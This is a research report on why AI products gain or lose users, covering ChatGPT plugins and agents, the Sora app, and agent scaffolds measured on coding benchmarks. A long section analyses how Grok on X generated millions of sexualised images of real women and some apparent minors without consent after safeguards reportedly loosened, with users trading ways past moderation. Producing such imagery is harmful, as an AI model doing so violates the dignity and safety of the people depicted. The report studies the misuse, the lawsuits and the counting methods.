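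His essay offers an argument rather than data, but the threshold model should include the effort it describes, which is thinking of what to ask. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes to think of and one minute to request. If people tolerate 10 minutes of effort on average, only 12% of those interested would make the request, compared with 90% if they already knew what to ask. People who have no idea that the tool can do the task would not consider whether it was worth the effort.

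Visible outputs can make it easier to discover what a product can do, as well as draw attention to it, as ChatGPT's screenshots may have done. According to Marketplace's *Is AI solving the right problems for consumers?* (2026), most consumers use free chatbots to search the web, not to run groups of agents that manage their lives. This may be because they do not know what else the tools can do, but Marketplace describes the gap as one between what the tools can do and what people find *useful*. Better discovery will not help if people know about a feature and do not want it.

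### Plugins, custom GPTs and agents

Several OpenAI products made AI easier to apply to particular tasks but failed to hold a large audience. They are a useful test because they had many of ChatGPT's advantages, including its name and existing users.

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call on outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. Subscribers had to switch to a special mode, install plugins from a store and choose up to three for a conversation. That spring, Altman told a group of developers that plugins other than web browsing had not yet found product-market fit, according to notes that one of them, Raza Habib, published and later took down. He suggested that people thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations in March 2024 and ended the remaining ones in April.

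By then OpenAI had moved on to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up with their own instructions and files, without writing code. When it opened the GPT Store in January 2024, OpenAI announced that people had already made more than 3 million of them, though many may have had no user except their maker. Custom GPTs lowered friction on one side of the market, since making one became very easy but finding a good one among millions did not. OpenAI returned to outside services in October 2025 with apps that open within a ChatGPT conversation.

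There seem to be no public user counts for plugins or custom GPTs to compare with ChatGPT's. The evidence is better for OpenAI's browser agents. Operator, which clicked and typed in a web browser for the user, launched in January 2025 for US subscribers paying $200 a month. In July OpenAI built its functions into ChatGPT Agent, which people on cheaper plans could use from the ordinary chat box, and then retired Operator. The change greatly lowered the price and effort of using a browser agent, though it wasn't only a change in packaging, because OpenAI had also trained a new model for ChatGPT Agent.

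The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* reports that ChatGPT Agent peaked close to its launch at around 4 million weekly users among paying subscribers, about 11% of the 35 million subscribers who used ChatGPT each week. Within a few months it had fallen below 1 million. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's 680 million weekly users would adopt it, but even the peak was below 1%. The company halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

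A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The article connects this to a wider problem, since many ChatGPT users don't realise they can photograph a dying plant or a computer error and ask for help. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some people did not know the product existed. It also criticises the name, because ChatGPT could already do many agent tasks without the product.

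The discovery problem is only part of the explanation, as The Decoder also lists problems with speed, reliability and security. Four million people found the agent, and at least three-quarters of that number had stopped using it within months. An agent that takes a long time to buy groceries and sometimes gets the order wrong may not be worth using. OpenAI responded by favouring specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which are easier to understand and to make reliable. If those do better, it will be hard to tell which improvement was responsible.

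OpenAI's later agent products grew much faster. Codex went from 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 to roughly 8 million in mid-July, by the company's own count. Overall use of OpenAI's agent tools rose about 2.5 times in the week after it released the model GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web (2026). This is some evidence that weak models had held the earlier agents back. But GPT-5.6 also runs ChatGPT Work, one of the new products, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the better model and how much from better packaging.

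### AI features that customers leave alone

Adding AI to software that people already use removes much of the effort of finding and learning a new product, but many of those features still go unused. In 2026, Banyan Software surveyed more than 260 founders and chief executives of companies that make industry-specific software. According to IT Brew's *Software operators are shipping AI features that customers don’t use*, 51% reported that fewer than one in four customers used the AI features in their products.

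Max Risen, who runs acquisitions at Banyan, blamed companies for building what they found impressive instead of solving a customer's problem. Piyush Patel of Algolia, a search company, told IT Brew that this has always happened in software, and that most people use only a few of the features in Word or Excel. He thinks AI has made it worse because companies can now build and release features quickly.

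The survey relies on what executives reported about their customers, and its results may not apply to general consumer products. It also does not distinguish customers who never noticed a feature from those who tried it and gave up. Despite these limits, it is evidence against the idea that placing a model inside a familiar product is usually enough. If cheaper development leads companies to release more features that nobody asked for, a smaller share of launches could succeed.

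### The Sora app

Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI videos, attracted many users and then lost them. OpenAI had introduced the original Sora model in early 2024. In September 2025 it released a separate app that let people put themselves into videos, together with a new model, Sora 2. The company compared this to "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Because the model was also new, the app was more than new packaging, but it is still a good test of whether an easy interface and highly visible outputs are enough to sustain use.

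They were enough for a fast start. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced that the app had passed 1 million downloads in less than five days, even though it required an invitation and was available only in North America. BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* (2025) gives an outside estimate of 627,000 downloads in the first seven days, which conflicts with Peebles's count. In the same tracking data, ChatGPT's iPhone app had 606,000 downloads in its first week.

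The comparison with ChatGPT favors Sora because ChatGPT's iPhone app came out about six months after the website, so anyone eager to try the chatbot had already had the chance. Sora's launch was still strikingly fast, especially since users needed an invitation. In the threshold model, this requirement would only add effort. But it may also have made the app more attractive by making it seem exclusive, or encouraged users to recruit their friends.

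Monthly downloads of OpenAI's Sora app rose from 0.5 million in September to 2.5 million in October and 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* reports these estimates from the analytics company Appfigures. The decline doesn't by itself show that the app failed, because in Bass's model new adoptions fall once about half of the eventual users have joined, even if they all stay. Sales of refrigerators to first-time buyers also decline when most homes have one.

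The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora grew to about 1 million active users and then dropped to around 500,000. People had downloaded the app more than 9 million times by the end of January, so most of those who tried it evidently did not stay.

RCTV, a much weaker source, reports that only 2% of people were still using the app after seven days and 1% after 30. It attributes these figures to the analytics company Sensor Tower, by way of an investor, Olivia Moore. They are hard to reconcile with half a million users, because 1% of 9.6 million downloads is fewer than 100,000 people. The sources may have counted activity differently, and some people used Sora on the web. In both accounts, most people tried the app and then abandoned it.

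Bass's equation cannot produce this pattern because it has no term for people who leave. The threshold model can fit it only if each visit counts as a new decision. A user may find that making a first video with a friend's face in it is well worth a minute, but that making the twentieth is not. Sora was also meant to be a social network, so each person who left could have made the app less interesting for those who stayed.

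Sora also cost OpenAI about $1 million a day, or roughly $2 per user per day at 500,000 users. The app was free and easy to use, but OpenAI still had to pay for the computing, and it wanted that capacity for coding, business and agent products. The Decoder also mentions copyright trouble and concern inside the company that low-quality videos could damage its brand. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, ending a planned deal for Disney to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion. It shut the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end date for the API, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

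A product can therefore close because it is too expensive to run at its current size, whatever its users think of it. With cheaper computing, 500,000 users might have been enough to keep Sora open. But *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had hoped for another mass-market sensation like ChatGPT, and Sora would still have fallen far short of that.

### A new capability in an old chat box

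GPT-4o's image generation was nearly the reverse of a packaging change. ChatGPT users had been able to ask for pictures since late 2023, when OpenAI connected the chatbot to a separate image model, DALL-E 3. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI switched to generating images with GPT-4o itself. People still typed requests into the same box, but the new system was much better at following detailed instructions, writing legible text in pictures and transforming uploaded photographs.

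Within days, social media was full of family photographs redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Altman wrote that OpenAI's graphics processors were "melting", and the company temporarily limited how many images people could make. On 31 March he announced that ChatGPT had added a million users in the previous hour. OpenAI said that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week.

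These figures come from OpenAI, and there is no matching count for DALL-E 3 to show how much use increased. The surge still strained its hardware, and a change of interface cannot explain it. Developers did not get the new image model through the API until late April, after the general public had it.

The tool had taken little effort to use for well over a year without a similar jump in use. The benefit increased in March, when the tool became able to do something that many people wanted. But the chat box probably still mattered. Hundreds of millions of people already had ChatGPT, and someone who saw a friend's portrait could make their own in a few minutes. The pictures were also easy to recognise and share, which would mean a high *q* in Bass's model. The same image model probably would not have spread as quickly if OpenAI had released it only through the API.

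The case suggests that when a capability is valuable but hard to access, better packaging can lead many more people to use it. Once it is easy to use, further growth has to come mainly from making the capability itself better or more appealing.

### The danger of arguing from famous successes

People who argue that interfaces drive adoption usually begin with ChatGPT. This is a biased sample, because an interface that nobody used would not have become a well-known example. Imagine that companies make 200 launches that reduce effort and 100 that do not, and that 5% of each group succeed. That gives ten successes that reduced effort and five that did not. Someone who studied only those 15 would find that two-thirds had reduced effort, and might conclude that reducing effort helps a launch succeed, even though it made no difference to the odds.

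The right comparison is between success rates, but that requires a count of failures, which is hard to get. Companies announce when a product reaches a million downloads but seldom when its users leave. The figures for ChatGPT Agent and Sora's active users came from reporters with inside sources. Most unsuccessful features have no public figures, so the few failures described here are not enough to calculate a success rate.

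Judging a product too early creates a similar bias. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* examines why its author, who had been somewhat cool on Sora, felt his impressions were "so off base" after he saw the first week's App Store charts. Six months later OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The charts had accurately measured how many people wanted to try Sora, but his initial doubts were a better guide to whether they would keep using it.

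The threshold model also risks becoming impossible to refute. If a launch succeeds, one can always say that effort had been the obstacle, and if it fails, that the benefit was too small. A real prediction would require measuring demand and effort before the launch. Good signs of unmet demand would be people paying for clumsy workarounds, waiting in a long queue for access or asking more skilled friends to use the tool for them. A staged rollout could then test the prediction.

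The model predicts the largest jumps in use where many people already want a result and only one obstacle remains. It predicts little increase from removing one of several obstacles or simplifying a tool that is already easy to use. The Bass model also predicts earlier growth when people can see what others have made. Identifying the next ChatGPT in advance with either model would require estimates of demand that outsiders rarely have. Neither model predicts whether people will still be using the product six months later.

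## Misuse at scale: Grok's image editing on X

Between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, the chatbot Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X. A large share were sexualised pictures of women, and many showed real people who had not consented. Elon Musk controlled both X and Grok's developer, xAI. About a week before this period, X had added a button for editing other people's images. The button's effect on the misuse is uncertain, because Grok could already edit photographs and the published counts mainly cover images that people requested by tagging Grok's public account in replies.

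### Earlier sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes, meaning AI-made sexual images or videos of real people, had been getting easier to make for eight years. In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, and code for doing this began to circulate. Using it required programming skill, a powerful computer and many pictures of the target. FakeApp, a desktop program released in early 2018, removed the need for programming skill. DeepNude, which appeared in June 2019, needed only one photograph. Its maker withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies spread. "Nudify" websites and messaging bots then let people make these images without installing software or owning a powerful computer.

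FakeApp did little more than make an already circulating method easier to use. Later tools also relied on better models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, notes that making such images became very easy while the underlying capabilities also grew substantially. By 2025, nudification was an established business. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 nudify websites and an estimate that the trade was worth more than $36 million.

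*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four steps that someone using these services still had to take: getting a tool, supplying a picture of the target, generating the result in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, a single reply could do all of this because the photograph was already in the thread and Grok posted its own output.

### What Grok could do before December

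X users can summon Grok by tagging its account in a public post, and it replies in the same thread. By April 2025, X's mobile app also let people edit images in other users' posts, through a menu that opened when they pressed and held a picture. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) describes this menu as hard to notice.

Sexual misuse also began well before December. According to Digital Camera World, Grok began answering requests to undress people in photographs with "I can't help with that" after an earlier controversy over such images. In June 2025, a user asked Grok to sexualise a photograph that a Glamour reporter had uploaded, according to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit against X and xAI.

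On 4 August xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content. The next day a reporter for The Verge found that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. The same month The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, warned xAI that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited", according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

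The City of Baltimore alleges that misuse grew after xAI made the service free to all users around 7 August, and "exploded" after 17 November, when xAI released Grok 4.1 with expanded image generation and editing. The city gives no counts for either increase. If it is right about Grok 4.1, both a better model and easier access contributed to the later surge. There seems to be no public record of which image model handled edits before and after the button appeared, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the weights stayed the same.

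### From the edit button to the restrictions

News reports give several dates for the edit button's release, but at least some users had it by 24 December, the date of a user's complaint reproduced in PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). Musk told his followers to try the feature on 25 December, and Roboin reported on the web version a day later.

On the web, an "Edit image" icon appeared when a user moved the mouse over a picture. The user typed a change and got the result in seconds. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that X turned the feature on by default, gave people no way to opt out, and did not notify them when someone edited their pictures. Anyone could already download an image and alter it with another AI tool, as Creative Bloq pointed out, but X reduced this to a click.

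Many of the first complaints came from artists worried about their work, but requests to undress people were already appearing. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X and found that Grok had fulfilled one on 17 December, a week before the earliest evidence of the button. It found more on 27 December and hundreds by 30 December. Its search would have missed any posts that users or X had since deleted.

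On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Two days later Grok's account posted about "lapses in safeguards". Baltimore treats the post as an admission by the companies, but the chatbot generates the account's text, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or thought.

X restricted image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers on 8 January (9 January in some reports, possibly because of time zones). On 14 January, X stopped the account from making images of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website. According to Gizmodo, X also disabled the tab that collected Grok's images, which made them harder to browse.

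### Counting the images

The best-known figures come from a New York Times article, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. Both totals include harmless images.

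The reporters examined a sample of 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, using one AI model to detect women and another to classify whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. They did not publish a matching share for the days before Musk's post, so sexualised images may have grown by more or less than fourteenfold.

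The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that Musk had sued over earlier research, reached a higher estimate. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made since 29 December and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised. Across all the images, that equates to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

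The Center's definition was broader than the Times's. It covered men and children as well as women, and it included any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear. The Center did not look at the requests, so its total includes invented people, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, also found that adult content creators were asking Grok to edit their own pictures to attract attention. The number of images made without consent must therefore be lower than the Center's estimate of 3 million sexualised images.

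Sampling error could shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. It matters more for the Center's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children, which is based on 101 images in the sample. The standard error of a count that size is roughly its square root, or 10. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, from 81 to 121 images in the sample, or about 19,000 to 28,000 in total. This range does not account for mistakes in judging age from a picture, which could be more serious.

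*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an earlier study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers some of the days before Musk's post. It collected 20,000 images that Grot had generated from 25 December to 1 January, classified them with an AI model, and found people in minimal clothing in 53%. A manual check of the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. The Center's figure was 101 in a sample of the same size, though the dates and definitions differ.

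Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The other five leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 a day, reasonably close to the 200,000 that the Times's estimate implies.

Oh's figure for the share of images that were sexualised, which TechSpot reports as 85%, is harder to reconcile with the other studies. It would mean Grok posted fewer than 200,000 images of any kind that day. The Times's daily average was almost 490,000, so Oh probably saw only part of the output. All the studies nonetheless found sexualised images on a very large scale.

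| Count | Period | Images examined | Share sexualised or in minimal clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41%, women only |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | From 29 December to 8 or 9 January | 20,000 | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Not given | 85% |

### What caused the surge

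The fourteenfold increase does not measure the effect of the button, because some users already had the button for at least seven of the nine days before Musk's post (22 to 30 December). The Times also counted only images that Grok's account posted. People who used the button could download the result or share it themselves, so much of what they made may be missing from the totals.

Of the 50,000 posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's data, 95% were replies, and in nearly all of these the person summoning Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. The reply account allowed these requests without the button, and some people had made them months earlier. People may still have learned from the button that Grok would edit any photograph they saw. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) links the flood of complaints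 to the button's launch. Testing that link would require daily counts from early December and separate figures for the button and the reply account.

Because Grok's account replied publicly, anyone reading a thread could see both the request and the result, and could copy the wording. In Bass's model, this would raise *q*, the influence of existing users on new ones. Public replies also made the abuse worse for the target, because the picture appeared under her own post, where her followers could see it. According to Indicator, Wired found that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make non-consensual sexualised images, but those chatbots did not publish the results under the victim's photograph. Still, public replies cannot fully explain the surge, because Grok's account had been public for months without one on this scale.

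Musk's post fits the timing much better. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) credits him with starting the trend, but The Quint's search suggests that he accelerated one already under way. The two large counts also suggest that the trend began before his post. The Center counted about 4.6 million images from 29 December and the Times 4.4 million from 31 December. If the counts are comparable, Grok made up to 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, which would be most of the Times's total for the nine days before Musk's post. This estimate is rough because both figures are rounded and the researchers collected their data separately.

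None of this could have happened if Grok had refused the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok had begun refusing similar requests after the earlier controversy, but that in late December it "apparently began granting a large number" of requests to modify other people's images. CNN reported that Musk had complained to xAI staff about restrictions on the image generator some weeks earlier, and that three members of xAI's small safety team left around the same time. BOOM's *Look What You Made Me Do (Cover by Grok xAI)*, which relays CNN's account, adds that the restrictions were then lifted. If xAI loosened its filters in December, that could explain the timing of the misuse as well as any change to the interface could. But there is no public log of the filters to show whether or when it did.

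Free access also helped, but it had been in place since August, so it does not explain why the surge came in late December. The surge most likely had several of these causes combined. Weak safeguards made the abuse possible, people learned how to take part from public replies, and Musk's example brought in many more. The button may also have contributed, but how much is unknown.

### The paywall as a partial reversal

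The paywall of 8 January only partly reversed free access, since subscribers could still use the reply account. Conger and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the number of images. This is good evidence that many people who would request a sexualised picture for free would not pay for a subscription to do so. Payment also ties an account to a card or bank, so fear of being identified may have deterred some people as much as the price did.

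The number of images posted probably fell more than the number made. Grok's website continued to produce explicit images for free, according to Futurism, which cited Wired. Someone who hit the paywall on X could therefore switch to the website, where the results did not appear in a public thread. Switching would have reduced public humiliation and imitation without stopping people from making the pictures.

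The paywall also did little to stop existing subscribers. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. X added its ban on revealing images of real people less than a week after the paywall, so later figures reflect both restrictions. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, as Indicator expected the trend to fade.

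From 19 February to 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues repeatedly sampled the newest public exchanges with Grok, collecting about 2.04 million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, or 2.5%. In late December, at least a quarter of the mentions in Bouchaud's collection were requests for an image. This compares finished images with requests, but the difference is large enough to suggest that image-making through the account had fallen sharply.

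Abuse continued at a lower rate. The researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041 of the conversations. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations because a user appeared to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok appeared to have complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The rest, 2.9% of the 50,041, were probably non-consensual. These rates are not directly comparable with the 53% or 65% from the height of the surge, because Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and did not count every picture of someone in swimwear.

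The confirmed cases came from 839 users. Of these, 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%. This concentration is roughly what the threshold model would predict, since extra cost and effort should drive away casual users first and leave the most determined. But there are no comparable figures for the height of the surge, so the abuse may have been just as concentrated then.

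Most of the pictures targeted one person, usually a woman. The AI model labelled 23% of the targets as private individuals, though in a test its labels for people's public roles matched human judgements only 52% of the time. Many requests also looked innocuous without the photograph they referred to. A filter that reads only the text would miss these, so Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that assess the whole conversation.

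### Lawsuits and later changes

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and European and British regulators opened investigations. In the US, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would prevent further abuse. They also wanted X's users to control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. That demand was about the product's design as well as the model's behaviour.

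In April 2026, X launched a photo editor in the box where people write their own posts, according to Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now*. People could still describe a change in words and have Grok make it, but the editor was now in their own draft instead of behind an icon on someone else's post.

Private lawsuits had begun in January, when St. Clair sued xAI over images of her, including one that users allegedly had Grok make from a photograph taken when she was 14. The company countersued in Texas for $75,000, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring disputes there, according to KTVZ. A class action followed on 23 January (Bloomberg Law, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026), and three more plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed another in March. Baltimore sued on 24 March under its consumer protection ordinance.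 By the summer, xAI was asking a federal judge to pause a civil suit while related criminal proceedings continued, according to KQED.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed consumer protection lawsuits against SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI, which SpaceX bought in February). Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, then misled the public about the protections that remained. In its complaint, Virginia also criticises the paywall, saying it "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

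Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, whatever the companies told consumers (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). This claim bears more directly on packaging. Penalties under state law can reach $25,000 for each wilful violation in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia. Both states also want court orders against further violations, which could force changes to the product.

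X and xAI blame users. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), X's safety team responded that the people who tried to make this material had knowingly broken the terms of service and worked hard to evade the safeguards, and that the company had acted promptly to tighten its protections. In July, xAI had also sued a user it accused of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok.

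The Quint found people on Reddit trading ways to get past Grok's moderation, and Virginia says in its complaint that users shared such methods openly. But deliberate evasion does not explain most of what researchers saw around New Year. Bouchaud documented Grok complying with openly sexual requests, and Fortune reported as late as 6 January that plainly worded ones still worked. The companies' statement also refers to "explicit" images, while the large counts include many pictures of people in swimwear, which the safeguards may never have been designed to block.

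Neither state's case had reached a decision by 2 December 2026.

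## Agent scaffolds and personal agents

An agent scaffold can let a model do things it could not do in a chat window, even though the model's weights stay the same. A chatbot can explain how to fix a bug, while the same model in a scaffold can open the file, change the code and run the tests. This makes agents the hardest packaging change to classify. It also makes mistakes more serious, because an agent that misreads a request can delete a file or send an email.

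### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To turn that text into action, a scaffold runs a loop:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's goal, a list of tools and a record of the work so far.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command that searches a folder.
3. The scaffold checks the action against the user's permissions. It may run the action at once, ask the user first or refuse.
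4. Ordinary software executes the action.
5. The scaffold adds the result to the record, often in shortened form, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies that it has finished, or when the run hits a limit on time or money.

Like ChatGPT's chat software, the scaffold gives the model memory during a task by resending the record so far at every step. Between tasks, it can save notes to a file and load them a week later. It can also store the passwords and access tokens for the user's email, so a permission granted once may last for months.

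*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as the controller in a feedback system. The model receives only the information that the scaffold puts in the prompt. If the scaffold cuts an error message from the record, even a very capable model cannot respond to it.

Feedback can greatly improve a model's results on long tasks without improving its first attempt at each step. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the whole task about 36% of the time. If error messages let it catch and repair half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 97.5% per step and about 60% for the whole task.

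The chat version could not have fixed the bug, although Sharkey and colleagues would count much of the ability to do so among the absolute capabilities that were there all along. That classification is of little help to someone who wants to know what a product can do today. It is more useful to treat each combination of model and scaffold as a system with its own abilities, which someone has to measure.

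### Early measurements

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first careful tests of how a scaffold affects an agent's performance. The test used SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project and checks the fix with the project's own tests. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of 300 tasks with a plain Linux command line and 18.0% with SWE-agent, a scaffold with commands designed for language models.

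SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, and its search returns at most 50 results. The editor discards changes that would introduce certain errors, such as broken syntax, and shows the model what went wrong. The scaffold also shortens older results to one line each so that they take up less of the prompt.

Yang and colleagues then changed these features one at a time. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines reduced the success rate from 18.0% to 12.7%, and removing the edit command reduced it to 10.3%. With a search tool modelled on those in code editors made for people, which showed one match at a time, the success rate was 12.0%. It was higher with no search tool (15.7%), because the model tended to go through every match and use up its budget.

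Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, since ten points on a maths test may mean something quite different from ten points on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect:

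1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
2. Add the improvement, such as a scaffold, and measure the new performance *p\**.
3. Estimate *C′*, the computation needed to train a model that reaches *p\** without the improvement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is LATS, a scaffold that explores several possible solutions as branches of a tree and uses test results to choose among them. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the scaffold's gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. Running LATS took about 80 times as much computation per problem, so users would have paid more each time they used it.

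The estimates are rough, because they come from results in other papers and apply only to particular benchmarks. The survey also covers fine-tuning methods, which fall outside packaging. The unit cannot be applied in the most striking cases. One agent in the survey used GPT-4 to search the web, write code and control a liquid-handling robot that carried out chemical experiments. *C′* does not exist for this agent, because no amount of extra training would let a model move a liquid without the equipment.

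### One model in several scaffolds

Tests from 2026 range from almost no difference between scaffolds to more than 40 percentage points.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, based on how long a human would take, that the model completes half the time. Many people had expected the commercial agents to do much better because so much work had gone into them.

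The four scaffolds differ mainly in what happens before each action. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The software then executes only the highest-rated one. Codex is close to ReAct but has a better file editor. Claude Code's main agent is also a simple loop, but it can start other agents to search or plan. Codex and Claude Code, the two commercial products, have much longer instructions, and their makers have tuned them for their own models.

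To see how much chance mattered, METR repeatedly resampled its results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to products designed to work with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present to reply. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex. The result is good evidence that elaborate scaffolds added little to unattended work, but it doesn't measure how much they help a programmer who checks in every few minutes.

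*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found small differences between scaffolds for two of three models. Each model attempted 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds, one with only a command line and two with extra tools for reading, searching and editing. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement.

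The choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for Kimi K3, which used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the command-line scaffold and 1.3 million in one of the others. A user might never notice the difference in quality, but the bill would be twice as large. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reports that the model's performance was robust across eight scaffold configurations, though DeepSeek has an interest in showing that its model works well everywhere.

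*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap. Its benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. The table gives the share of 39 tasks that each combination solved.

| Model | Its developer's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% | 51.3% |
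| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 100% |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6, so it makes little sense to call it good or bad in general. Part of the explanation is that GPT-5.4 read its answers from pictures of charts in 56% of cases in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Agents that turned to a chart after abandoning the paper's code were right only about half the time.

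Opus 4.5 scored the same in OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some outcomes would differ by chance even between two runs of the same scaffold. Reasoning settings also varied between some cells in the table, so the scaffold may not account for every difference.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require web research and file reading. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points across three scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. The Opus figure excludes attempts affected by a software defect, and counting those attempts as failures reduces it to 14 points. One scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the design of the agent loop.

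Small tests can exaggerate such effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting that selects the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four of 15 customer-service tasks. Random variation alone shifted the score by about two tasks.

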